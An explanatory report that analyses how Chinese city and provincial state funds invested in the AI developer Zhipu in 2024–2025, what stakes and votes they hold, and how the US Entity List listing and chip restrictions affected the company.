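# Chinese state-owned funds' investments in Zhipu AI, 2024–2025

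## Which state funds invested in Zhipu, and how much

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers from Tsinghua University started it in June 2019. It grew out of the work of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Liu and Jia (2025) report in *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* that its founder, Tang Jie, was a professor in the university's computer science department. Its models are called GLM, for General Language Model, and anyone can download many of them. Its early money came from private and foreign backers. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) lists the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, the phone maker Xiaomi,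 the venture investors HongShan and Hillhouse, and Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Yicai Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Gets USD2.8 Billion Valuation After Latest Fundraiser* puts Prosperity7's investment in the first half of 2024 at US$400 million, though that may be the size of the whole round.

Local state funds became prominent among Zhipu's investors in 2024 and 2025. These are investment companies or partnerships that a Chinese provincial, city or district government owns or controls. The government often invests indirectly, through a fund run by a state company it owns. One of Zhipu's investors, the Hangzhou City Investment Industrial Fund, works this way. TechNode (2025) reports that the fund was set up in June 2023 under the Hangzhou City Investment group to promote industry and urban development, and has a registered capital of 10 billion yuan. In Zhuhai,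 a city next to Macau, the investor was Huafa Group, which the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba describes as the city's largest general state-owned group. Huafa also manages a set of funds that Zhuhai announced in September 2024 and hopes to expand to 80 billion yuan with outside capital.

Unlike a subsidy, shares in an AI company give a city an asset that may rise in value, even if the company is hundreds of kilometres away. The city can also use the negotiation to ask for something local, such as a subsidiary or a research centre. Rivalry between cities also encourages these investments. In March 2025 Reuters described Chinese cities as competing to back promising AI start-ups, in a sector that the central government considers crucial to its technology contest with the United States. DeepSeek, an AI developer from Hangzhou, had just drawn wide attention with models that performed close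 to Western ones at lower cost, which showed city governments how a local AI company could improve a city's reputation.

### The funds that joined in 2024

The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the city government controls, invested an undisclosed sum in Zhipu in March 2024, according to local media reports cited in Shen's *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders*. In September 2024, Zhongguancun Science City Co., an investment company of Beijing's Haidian district, led a funding round. The round valued Zhipu at 20 billion yuan before the new investment, according to Lee's *Zhipu raises 3 billion yuan in new funding*.

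On 1 November 2024, the company register listed several state investors in Zhipu. Using the corporate database Qichacha, Shen found that they included the Beijing AI fund, with a 1.49% stake, and two funds controlled by the governments of Shenzhen and Hubei province. Shen does not name those two funds or say what they paid. The entries may record the September round, since registration can come weeks after payment, so treating them as a separate round could count the same money twice.

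Shen reports that the Beijing fund "injected 465,090 yuan", or about US$65,000, for its 1.49% stake. That figure is badly misleading as a price, because it would value all of Zhipu at about 31 million yuan when investors were valuing it at 20 billion yuan.

Chinese company registers record registered capital, which is the nominal value of a company's shares. An investor in a successful start-up pays many times that value, and the excess goes into a capital reserve that does not count as registered capital. The November entries raised Zhipu's registered capital from 27.91 million yuan to about 31.07 million. The reported 465,090 yuan is 1.5% of the new total, so it shows the fund's stake in the company, not the price it paid. At a company value of 20 billion yuan, a 1.49% stake is worth roughly 300 million yuan, more than 600 times the reported sum. This is an estimate of what the fund paid,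 since it may have bought some of its shares earlier at a lower price, but it is the right order of magnitude.

Zhipu's next round, announced on 17 December 2024, was larger, at 3 billion yuan. TechNode's *AI unicorn Zhipu raises 412 million in new funding round* (2024) mentions several strategic investors and state-owned enterprises, along with the existing shareholder Legend Capital, and Lee also mentions state-backed entities. Neither names the state investors, so their share is even harder to determine than in the previous round. It could be anything from a token amount to most of the 3 billion.

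### Five deals between March and July 2025

Cities invested in Zhipu one after another in 2025, and this time most of them publicised it. The first deal, on 3 March, came less than two months after the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Raises 1 Billion Yuan* (2025) says local government-backed firms led the round. Two of them were from Hangzhou, and *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding* (zhangxinyue, 2025) calls the deal the first investment by the city's state capital in a developer of large models.

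Zhuhai followed ten days later, as Caixin's *Chinese Startup Zhipu AI Raises $207 Million Funding* (2025) reports, and Chengdu less than a week after that. Mo and Goh cite the state newspaper Beijing News for the Chengdu figure in *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree*. Beijing's AI fund invested more money in April, in a deal that attracted much less publicity than the others. Shanghai's investment was the last of the five and the joint largest. The investors and Zhipu signed the deal on stage at a company conference on 2 July, and zhangxinyue (2025) covers it in most detail in *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*.

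| Date | Investor | Owning government | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Zhongguancun Science City Co. | Haidian district, Beijing | Unknown; led a round | Lee |
| 1 November 2024 (date of registration) | Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | Beijing | Unknown; 1.49% stake | Shen |
| 1 November 2024 (date of registration) | A Shenzhen fund | Shenzhen | Unknown | Shen |
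| 1 November 2024 (date of registration) | A Hubei fund | Hubei province | Unknown | Shen |
| 17 December 2024 | State-owned enterprises, names unknown | Unknown | Unknown part of a 3 billion yuan round | TechNode |
| 3 March 2025 | Hangzhou City Investment Industrial Fund | Hangzhou | Unknown part of a round of over 1 billion yuan | zhangxinyue |
| 3 March 2025 | Shangcheng Capital | Shangcheng district, Hangzhou | Unknown part of the same round | zhangxinyue |
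| 13 March 2025 | Huafa Group | Zhuhai | 500 million yuan | Caixin |
| 19 March 2025 | Fund of the Chengdu Hi-Tech Industrial Development Zone | Chengdu | 300 million yuan | Mo and Goh |
| April 2025 | Beijing's AI industry fund | Beijing | 200 million yuan | Liu and Jia |
| 2 July 2025 | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group | Shanghai | 1 billion yuan together, in tranches | zhangxinyue |

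Only the rows for Zhuhai, Chengdu and Beijing (April 2025) give the amount that a single investor put in. The figure reported for Hangzhou is the size of the whole round. Reuters calls the Hangzhou fund one of the major investors in that round, so others may have contributed, and nobody has shown that Hangzhou itself invested a billion yuan.

DealStreetAsia counts 3 billion yuan from five deals in the first seven months of 2025 and attributes all of it to state investors. This total is the sum of the announced amounts: 1 billion yuan from the Hangzhou round, 500 million, 300 million, 200 million, and 1 billion from Shanghai. It therefore includes the whole Hangzhou round as state money and the full amount Shanghai promised as if it had already been paid.

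Only the first tranche of Shanghai's investment was complete when Zhipu announced the deal, zhangxinyue reported. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Zhipu's formal English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives some idea of what happened afterwards. Before Zhipu went public, its outside investors had the right to demand their money back in some circumstances, so the accounts list their stakes as a debt, under "financial instruments issued to investors". That debt grew by 3.40 billion yuan during 2025, of which 0.94 billion was an upward revaluation of what Zhipu already owed. The remaining 2.46 billion or so is the best available estimate of new investment for the year, about half a billion less than the cities and Zhipu had announced.

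Knowledge Atlas Technology gives no reason for the gap. An outstanding Shanghai tranche would account for most of it. This is consistent with Zhipu's share capital, which was 40.28 million yuan at the end of both June and December 2025, so any more Shanghai money that arrived in the second half of the year did not buy newly issued shares. There are other possible explanations. For example, some investors may have paid for shares without a right to get their money back, and the accounts would record those payments elsewhere.

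The larger totals in the press also call for caution. Liu and Jia cite a calculation by the financial news outlet Caixin that Zhipu had raised more than 10 billion yuan before Shanghai's investment. Zhipu's debt to investors did reach 10.07 billion yuan at the end of 2025, but 1.41 billion of that came from revaluations in 2024 and 2025. That leaves at most about 8.7 billion yuan in actual money, including Shanghai's first payment.

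### What the cities announced in return

Each of the four cities outside Beijing attached local plans to its investment. In Hangzhou, according to zhangxinyue's report of the March round, Zhipu had already set up a subsidiary, Zhejiang Zhipu Xinpian Technology Co., to sell AI services to businesses in Zhejiang province and the wider Yangtze River Delta.

Chengdu asked for more in return for its 300 million yuan. Under the deal that Mo and Goh describe, Zhipu is to develop a regional model for Sichuan province, called "Zhipu Zhuge", and build a model training centre and a research facility in the city. Liu and Jia write that the aim was to give Sichuan its first major AI model. These plans are ambitious for that sum, and a training centre in particular can be very expensive. Neither account gives a budget for it or makes clear who would pay.

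Huafa, Zhipu and Zhuhai's high-tech zone had signed a partnership agreement and opened what Laoyaoba calls the first city-level "space" for GLM models before Huafa announced its 500 million yuan investment. The partnership is meant to combine Zhipu's models and its online platform, through which businesses rent access to them, with Zhuhai's existing computing capacity and industries. When Huafa announced the investment, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of plans for further joint work on computing power, specialised applications and an AI research institute, but gave no dates or amounts.

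Zhipu and its two new Shanghai shareholders agreed to develop AI computing facilities in the city with two other local companies, Shanghai Instrument and Electronics and SPD Group. In March 2025, Zhipu had joined the "Model Power Community", a network of AI businesses that Zhangjiang Group leads. Zhangjiang Group therefore already had a working relationship with Zhipu when it invested, as did the investor in Zhuhai.

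Reports of Beijing's 200 million yuan investment in April mention no such terms. Beijing had less to ask for because Zhipu already had its headquarters there.

All of these terms concern business activity in a particular place. None of the announcements mentions giving investors a say over how Zhipu trains its models, which customers it serves or when it releases a product. This is only weak evidence that the investors lack control, because investors normally set out their shareholder rights in contracts and the company's articles of association rather than in press announcements.

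### The money beside Zhipu's spending

Three billion yuan is a large sum for a company of Zhipu's size, but it is similar to what Zhipu spent each year on research and development, which was 2.20 billion yuan in 2024 and 3.18 billion in 2025. Knowledge Atlas Technology attributes the increase to a larger research team, more share-based pay, and higher fees to outside suppliers of computing power. Revenue more than doubled in 2025, but only to 724 million yuan.

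Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025. This figure somewhat overstates how fast it was using up cash, because about 1.5 billion of the loss involved no cash. Of that, 0.94 billion came from revaluing investors' stakes and 0.56 billion from shares given to staff. Without those items and the costs of going public, the loss was 3.18 billion.

On these figures, the full 3 billion yuan would have covered about eleven months of Zhipu's research spending in 2025, and the 2.46 billion recorded in the accounts about nine. Zhipu's cash barely changed over the year, ending 2025 at 2.26 billion yuan.

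Local state funds were very important to Zhipu for a short time. In the first seven months of 2025, they took part in every funding deal that DealStreetAsia counts, and without new investment Zhipu would have had to borrow heavily or cut its research. Borrowing was a real option. Its bank loans rose from 137 million to 689 million yuan over the year, and it ended the year with 5.24 billion yuan of unused bank credit. These figures make it hard to argue that any single city could have caused Zhipu to fail by withholding its investment. Zhuhai's 500 million yuan, the largest sum from a single named fund, would have paid for roughly two months of research.

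Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share, which valued it at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale raised about HK$5.0 billion (4.52 billion yuan), 1.5 times the total promised in the five state deals of 2025. In July 2026 the company raised a further HK$31.41 billion from new shares, according to its legal adviser, Linklaters (2026).

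## The view that the funds bought local industry and returns, not control

One view is that these deals were ordinary local industrial policy, in which the cities wanted local business and a profit and left the founders to run the company. If so, the funds should hold small stakes bought at the price private investors paid, the founders should have more votes than the funds, and local business should follow the investments. The shareholder list Zhipu published when it went public makes most of this easy to check.

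### What the funds own

Zhipu's articles of association, 北京智譜華章科技's *章程* (2026), list the 47 shareholders who founded the company in its present legal form, with their holdings on 31 January 2025. The investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai are not among them, so they must have bought either shares that Zhipu issued later or existing shares from another holder. Zhipu had 445,843,090 shares in June 2026. Of these, it sold 43,032,400 in the listing, and 362,243,750 came from the 47 founding shareholders' holdings, adjusted for a ten-for-one split. The remaining 40,566,940 are the new shares issued between January 2025 and the listing, which made up about 10% of the company before the listing and 9% after it.

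Local state funds bought 32.2 million of these 40.6 million shares. Their individual stakes are in line with what they paid. At the post-money valuation of 24.377 billion yuan, Huafa's 500 million yuan would buy 2.05% and Chengdu's 300 million would buy 1.23%. Both figures match the stakes Zhipu disclosed just before the listing.

The funds also paid less for their shares than some of the amounts announced in the press. The two Hangzhou funds paid 450 million yuan of their billion-yuan round. Shanghai's fund paid 500 million, half of what it had announced, and received no more new shares before the listing. In total, local state funds paid 1.95 billion yuan for new shares in 2025, about two-thirds of the 3 billion that DealStreetAsia counted. The Beijing AI fund paid 200 million yuan for its 2024 stake, less than the roughly 300 million that the later valuation suggested.

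The state's total stake depends on what counts as state money. The narrow count below covers eight funds that get all or nearly all their money from a city or district government. The wide count adds funds with a smaller majority of local state money, two funds whose manager belongs to a provincial government, and a fund that invests China's national pension reserve. It also adds two smaller holders that appear to be the Hubei and Shenzhen funds Shen reported.

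| Fund | Source of the state link | Shares (millions) | Stake, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | 8.26 | 1.85% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai | 8.26 | 1.85% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | 8.26 | 1.85% |
| Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | Beijing | 7.96 | 1.78% |
| Hangzhou City Investment Industrial Fund | Hangzhou | 5.78 | 1.30% |
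| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | 4.96 | 1.11% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu Hi-Tech Zone | 4.96 | 1.11% |
| Shangcheng Linghang | Shangcheng district, Hangzhou | 1.65 | 0.37% |
| Narrow total | | 50.09 | 11.2% |
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin (two-thirds of the money) | 15.70 | 3.52% |
| Two Fortune Capital funds | Hunan province (controls the manager) | 8.82 | 1.98% |
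| Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | National pension reserve | 6.69 | 1.50% |
| 5G Fund | Hubei province | 2.09 | 0.47% |
| Junlian Jinfan | Xiamen (70% of the money) | 1.75 | 0.39% |
| Zhaoshang Shuke | Shenzhen | 0.99 | 0.22% |
| Wide total | | 86.13 | 19.3% |

Haihe Fuxin Youda, a fund that attracted almost no press coverage, holds the largest state-linked stake. It paid 950 million yuan in December 2024, nearly twice as much as Huafa. The wide total may still be slightly too low, because Zhipu described the owners of only its larger shareholders, and some of the smaller ones may also have state money.

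From December 2024 to May 2025, local state funds and private investors such as Legend Capital and Lenovo's venture arm all paid the same 60.52 yuan a share, adjusted for the later split. One would expect this from cities that hoped to make money, though cities that wanted influence would also have had no reason to pay more.

### Who casts the votes

Zhipu's founders hold more shares than all the state-linked funds combined. Five founders and three partnerships vote together under an April 2023 agreement, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). They held 133.0 million shares in June 2026, or 29.8% of the company. The sale of new shares in July reduced their stake to 28.6%.

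Two of the partnerships, Huihui and Zhideng, hold shares for staff. They are registered in Hengqin, a part of Zhuhai, but are not Zhuhai government funds. Together they own 15% of Zhipu, so counting them as government funds would more than double the local state funds' apparent stake. Huihui has 426 limited partners, all current or former employees, and Zhideng has 25, who are employees and consultants. Limited partners have a financial interest in a partnership, while its general partner runs it and casts its votes. Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman and one of its founders, is the general partner of both, and of the third partnership, Beijing Lianpai. Through the three partnerships and his own shares, Liu casts 101.6 million votes, twice as many as the eight local state funds combined.

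Some governments have also put private managers in charge of their funds. Pudong district supplied 99.8% of the money in Shanghai's fund, but an individual, Zhang Tao, ultimately controls the general partner. Another individual, Wei Lidong, controls the general partner of the Tianjin fund. Under Zhipu's articles, the managing partner represents a partnership at shareholder meetings. Still, a manager who depends on one government for nearly all of a fund's money is unlikely to ignore that government's wishes, so the counts above include these funds.

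Holders of 347.9 million shares, 78% of the total, took part in the annual meeting on 22 June 2026, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *於2026年6月22日舉行之年度股東會投票表決結果* (2026). A special resolution needs two-thirds of the votes present, so about 116.0 million votes could have blocked one. The founders' group had 38% of the votes present, enough to block one alone. The eight local state funds had at most 14%. Even on the wide count, the state-linked holders had at most 25%, which is 30 million votes short of what they needed to block a resolution.

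These holdings are a reliable minimum because the funds could not sell for a year after the listing. Turnout is less predictable. The shareholders in the wide count, voting together, could have blocked a special resolution if fewer than about 258 million votes had been present, a turnout below 58%. The founders and these funds alone hold 49% of the shares.

The founders do not have complete control either. Shareholders appoint and remove directors by ordinary resolution, which needs more than half of the votes present. At the June turnout, the founders were 41 million votes short of being able to pass one alone, and the other shareholders together could have outvoted them. But the eight local state funds would have needed 124 million votes from other investors to do so.

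Nobody present at the vote opposed or abstained on any special resolution, including the plan to list shares in Shanghai. This is only weak evidence about how independent the funds are, since the listing would probably suit the funds as well as the founders.

State shareholders have the most power in votes where the founders cannot take part. In June, shareholders voted on whether to confirm Zhipu's dealings since January 2023 with related parties, such as its own shareholders. The founders' group and seven other shareholders could not vote because they had an interest in these dealings, which left 163.1 million votes. If all the remaining shareholders had attended, the eight local state funds would have held 31% of these votes and the wide group 48%, even without two of its members who could not vote. The wide group would have needed only a few allies to defeat the item. Nobody voted against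 it, but holders of 2,974,356 shares abstained. Chengdu's fund owns exactly that many unlisted shares, so it was probably the one that abstained, for reasons it has not made public.

### Other ways to influence Zhipu

Before the listing, investors had contractual rights well beyond their votes, including rights to information, to buy new shares before outsiders, to get their money back in some circumstances, and to nominate directors. Zhipu also disclosed that it spent their money according to an annual budget they had approved. This approval right is the clearest evidence against the claim that the cities were passive shareholders. It could affect how much Zhipu spent on research or computing power, but state funds shared it with private investors, and there is no record of any fund using it to force a change.

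The four cities that first invested in 2025 held their special rights for less than a year. Under an agreement of 27 June 2025, the investors' right to get their money back ended when Zhipu first applied to list, but would have returned if the listing had failed. Their other special rights ended automatically just before trading began on 8 January 2026.

A director can stay on the board after an investor's right to nominate one has ended. Legend Capital used its right to nominate Li Jiaqing, who is still a director. Legend also manages the pension reserve fund and Xiamen's fund, which together own 31% of the Zhipu shares it manages, so some state money is behind that seat even though a private firm nominated the director.

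It is less clear whom Wang Meng represents. Knowledge Atlas Technology listed Wang as a non-executive director in December 2025, and Wang remained on the board after the June meeting, but neither announcement mentions an employer or a nominating shareholder. Even if a state fund nominated Wang, it would hold one of nine seats. Three founders and another Zhipu executive hold four, and independent directors hold three.

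Today the funds have the same rights as other shareholders. Under the articles, holders of 1% can put a motion to a shareholder meeting, and seven of the eight local state funds hold enough shares to do this alone. The motion must concern something shareholders have the power to decide, such as who sits on the board or how Zhipu distributes its profits. The articles do not list choosing customers or setting a model's release date among those powers. A substantial change to Zhipu's main business requires a special resolution of shareholders, which the founders can block.

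Shareholders with 10% can ask for an extra meeting and, if the board and its audit committee fail to call one, can call it themselves once they have held their shares for 90 days. The eight funds together had 10.8% after the July share sale, just enough to do this. Only the smallest, Shangcheng Linghang, could drop out without taking the group below 10%. The planned Shanghai listing could remove even this power, because the eight funds will own 9.9% if Zhipu issues the maximum number of new shares.

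Chinese governments sometimes hold "golden shares", small stakes that come with special rights such as a veto. Zhipu's articles rule these out in the parent company, where every share is an ordinary share with one vote. A government could hold one in a subsidiary, but when Zhipu listed, it wholly owned every subsidiary except one, in which a private investor held 30%.

Article 13 of the company's articles also commits Zhipu to setting up a Communist Party organisation and providing what it needs for its activities. China's Company Law requires this of companies in general, so Zhipu would have such a clause even without state investors. In companies that the state owns or controls, the law also gives the Party organisation a leading role, which includes discussing major business decisions. Article 13 gives it no such role. The clause is therefore poor evidence of state control, although a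 Party organisation may have informal influence that no company document records.

### What the cities got for their money

The strongest evidence for local industrial policy is the structure of Zhipu's business. By the time it listed, Zhipu had subsidiaries named after Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai, Shanghai, Tianjin and the Hubei city of Huangshi, so most of the places that invested had a local Zhipu company they could present as a result of their investment.

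Tianjin probably wanted the money it invested in Zhipu, or an equal amount, to go into a local company. Zhipu set up its Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024 with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, and two months later the Tianjin fund paid the same sum for its Zhipu shares. A Beijing subsidiary founded in September 2024 has a registered capital of 300 million yuan, the amount that the Daxing district's fund invested. The Beijing match could easily be a coincidence, since 300 million is a round number, but the Tianjin match is less likely to be one.

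Such a condition gives a city real influence over where Zhipu puts its money and staff. This supports the view that the cities wanted local industry, but it also means that "no control" understates what they got. Nothing in the shareholdings or the articles extends that influence to how Zhipu builds its models.

Hangzhou's relationship with Zhipu has continued since the listing. In October 2026 a 1 billion yuan venture capital fund that will invest in unlisted companies appeared in the company register, according to *智谱、杭州国资等成立智能创投合伙企业*, a notice in the financial newspaper 证券时报. Its partners include Zhipu's Zhejiang subsidiary and Hangzhou Shangcheng Linghang, which is probably the district investor that already owns 0.37% of Zhipu. The fund is a further step in Hangzhou's effort to build a local AI industry, and Zhipu is now helping to pay for it. It also gives Hangzhou and Zhipu a shared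 financial interest that would continue even if Hangzhou sold all its Zhipu shares.

Governments can also influence Zhipu as customers. Its clients include public bodies, and it has developed models that monitor bus traffic for city transport systems. Even without owning shares, a large public customer could ask for changes to a product or threaten to leave, so a city's shareholding does not fully measure its influence over Zhipu.

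### When the funds can sell

Under Zhipu's articles, investors who bought shares before the listing cannot sell them until January 2027. Every city has kept its stake, but this is not evidence of a long-term political commitment while the restriction applies.

The funds will have a strong financial reason to sell. Those that invested in 2025 paid the equivalent of about HK$67 a share. Zhipu listed at HK$116.20 and sold new shares at HK$1,588 in July 2026. 证券时报 reported that the price had fallen to HK$657.5 by 5 October. At that price, Huafa's stake was still worth about HK$5.4 billion, roughly ten times what it had paid.

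The eight local state funds will not be able to sell all their shares at once on the Hong Kong exchange, because only about 40% are H shares and the rest are unlisted. Converting unlisted shares into H shares needs regulatory approval but no vote by the other shareholders. Tencent and Legend Capital converted all their shares at the listing. The cities may be holding some shares for the planned listing in Shanghai.

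If a city sells much of its stake in 2027 while its local projects with Zhipu continue, that would be good evidence that it invested for industry and returns. If it keeps the shares, its motive will be harder to tell, because it could be waiting for the price to recover or trying to keep its influence.

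## The view that Zhipu serves the Chinese state: the US Entity List decision and the reply

People who see Zhipu as an instrument of the Chinese government point mainly to its work and its customers, since a company can serve a state that owns little of it. They treat the local state funds' investments as another sign that Zhipu is close to the government. The US government acted on a version of this view in January 2025, when it put Zhipu on the Entity List.

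### The rule of 16 January 2025

The Entity List rule (Federal Register, 2025, volume 90, page 4617) names ten companies: Zhipu's parent company, five subsidiaries in Beijing, and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The stated reason, given in one sentence, is that these companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

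Anyone sending the ten companies an item covered by US export regulations now needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. Covered items include American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list, says in its *Entity List FAQs* (2025) that American companies may still do other business with a listed company, but it advises caution.

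A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep Zhipu on the list indefinitely.

The rule does not mention Zhipu's state shareholders. It gives no evidence for the listing and names no military customer, project or contract. It is more specific about the eleventh company added, a Beijing firm accused of helping to develop lithography equipment for advanced chip factories. The committee must have "specific and articulable facts" behind each decision, but it does not have to publish them, and some may be classified. It can also list a company because it poses a significant risk of acting against US interests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee had proof that Zhipu worked for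 the armed forces or was judging what Zhipu might do.

Diplomacy also affects the list. The January rule removed three Indian nuclear organisations to make energy cooperation with India easier. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the official in charge of export controls, presented the changes as a message about both "consequences" and "incentives". Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the additions. Zhipu's listing is therefore a poor measure of how much closer it is to the state than its unlisted rivals.

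The military argument has become somewhat stronger since 2025 because Zhipu's models have improved. *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Zhipu was narrowing the gap with leading American companies in cybersecurity models, which can help attackers as well as defenders. But anyone, including the Chinese armed forces, can download many of Zhipu's models without its help, so the models' usefulness is not evidence that Zhipu works for the military.

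### OpenAI's account of Zhipu's government ties

In June 2025, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, described Zhipu as backed by the Chinese Communist Party and accused it of trying to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before Western rivals could get there, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI* (2025). OpenAI said Zhipu was supplying governments and state-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya with "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that a government can run under its own control. It said some of these systems came with hardware from the Chinese company Huawei. A government that builds its services on one supplier's system may find it hard to switch later, which could give China lasting influence.

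Zhipu, under its corporate name Knowledge Atlas Technology, openly describes exporting "national-level large model infrastructure" as sovereign AI in its results for 2025. But the sales were small when OpenAI wrote. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 18.8 million yuan (about US$2.6 million) from all its foreign customers, or 9.8% of its revenue.

OpenAI's figure for state money is much less reliable. OpenAI said that Zhipu had more than US$1.4 billion in state investment, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*. That is more than the 8.36 billion yuan (about US$1.2 billion) Zhipu had raised from all its investors. The eight local state funds in the narrow count paid 2.95 billion yuan (about US$410 million). Even at the highest price anyone paid Zhipu before it went public, the shares in the wide count would have cost about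 US$730 million. The press said Zhipu had raised 10 billion yuan (about US$1.4 billion), and OpenAI may have treated all of it as state money.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest. A month earlier it had launched OpenAI for Countries, its own programme for governments, and Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) reported that Zhipu was offering governments an alternative to it. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* describes the two companies as pursuing many of the same customers. This commercial interest does not make OpenAI's account false, and Zhipu confirms the sales. But an ambitious company would also sell to foreign governments for its own profit, as OpenAI was doing, so the sales alone cannot show that Beijing directs Zhipu.

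MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) takes the milder view that Zhipu's closeness to the government both helps and harms the company, with the US decision among the harms. This view does not assume that the state controls Zhipu, and it fits the public evidence better than OpenAI's.

### Zhipu's reply

Zhipu replied on 15 January 2025, a day before the rule took effect, in a statement that Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full. The company said that the decision "lacks factual basis" and that the listing would not materially affect its business because it has all the core technology for large models.

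Zhipu gave little support for the first claim. Its statement describes its models, online platform and tens of millions of users, but does not mention the military or deny that Zhipu has military customers or does military research. It therefore does not address the accusation, for which no evidence has been published.

The second claim is easier to test, because almost two years have passed.

### Chips, models and revenue after the listing

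The listing mainly threatened Zhipu's supply of chips rather than its core technology, which is its models and the software for training them. The United States had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to all of China since October 2022, so the listing affected Zhipu less than it would have affected a company with free access to them.

Zhipu also rents most of its computing power. In 2024 it spent 1.55 billion yuan on computing services, 71% of its research and development costs. The Entity List restricts what suppliers can send to Zhipu, but did not stop it from renting time on chips that another company already owned. In the first half of 2025, just after Zhipu was added to the list, its spending on these services reached 1.15 billion yuan, nearly double that of a year earlier. When it went public, Zhipu told investors that from 2022 to mid-2025 it had not relied on any items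 covered by US export rules. Renting chips rather than owning them makes this claim easier to believe.

Buying hardware may have become harder for Zhipu. Its capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. But the fall could also reflect a preference for renting hardware.

Meanwhile, Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips. For GLM-5, the main model it released in early 2026, its engineers rewrote low-level software to suit the chips, and the company says the model runs on them about as efficiently as on the best foreign ones. By September 2026 Zhipu was running models on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). Running a finished model on these chips is easier than training a new one, and Zhipu still uses a mix of its own clusters,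 rented computing power and purchased services.

Zhipu did run short of computing power. It has reported since February 2026 that demand exceeds supply, which it attributes to a surge in use by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. It raised prices in response, and by March 2026 it was charging businesses 83% more for access to its models than at the end of 2025. With unrestricted access to American chips, Zhipu might have served more of this demand, but it still grew rapidly. Yicai Global reports that in the first half of 2026, revenue rose fivefold from a year earlier to 954 million yuan and the net loss narrowed by 12% to 2.1 billion yuan.

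Zhipu's growth came from customers who use its models online. Their share of revenue rose sharply, while the share from systems installed on customers' premises fell from 85% to 14%. Sovereign AI projects often need such installations, so they are unlikely to have driven the growth.

Zhipu's forecast about its business held up well for nearly two years, but its next large model, GLM-5.5, has been a harder test. In *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, Faisal (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed insiders, that Zhipu first planned to release the model in November 2026 and then aimed for the end of the year. One insider said that new US restrictions could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

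Those restrictions target rented computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, due for publication on 19 November 2026, on American chips in data centres outside the United States. A supplier will need an export licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The rule covers Chinese companies in general, so it would apply to Zhipu even if the company had never been on the Entity List.

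The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives a second cause of the delay. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. If those defences are slowing GLM-5.5, Zhipu depends to some extent on American models, which bears directly on its claim to have all the core technology. The insiders' account does not show how much of the delay comes from each cause.

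### Whether US measures pushed Zhipu towards state money

The state's share of new money in Zhipu jumped before the US added the company to the Entity List in January 2025, according to the details of each funding round that Zhipu disclosed when it went public. This timing is evidence against the view that the US decision scared off private investors and left the state to replace them, although four cities that had never invested in Zhipu did announce deals between March and July 2025.

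| Funding round completed | New money (billion yuan) | From local state funds (billion yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1.36 | 0.40 | 29% |
| December 2024 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 91% |
| May 2025, after the listing | 2.46 | 1.95 | 79% |

These figures include funds from Tianjin, Hubei, Shenzhen and Xiamen that are only in the wide count. The Tianjin fund's 950 million yuan was half of the December round, but even without it the state's share would have been 82%. Zhipu had therefore turned to local state funds at least a month before the US decision, and their share did not grow afterwards.

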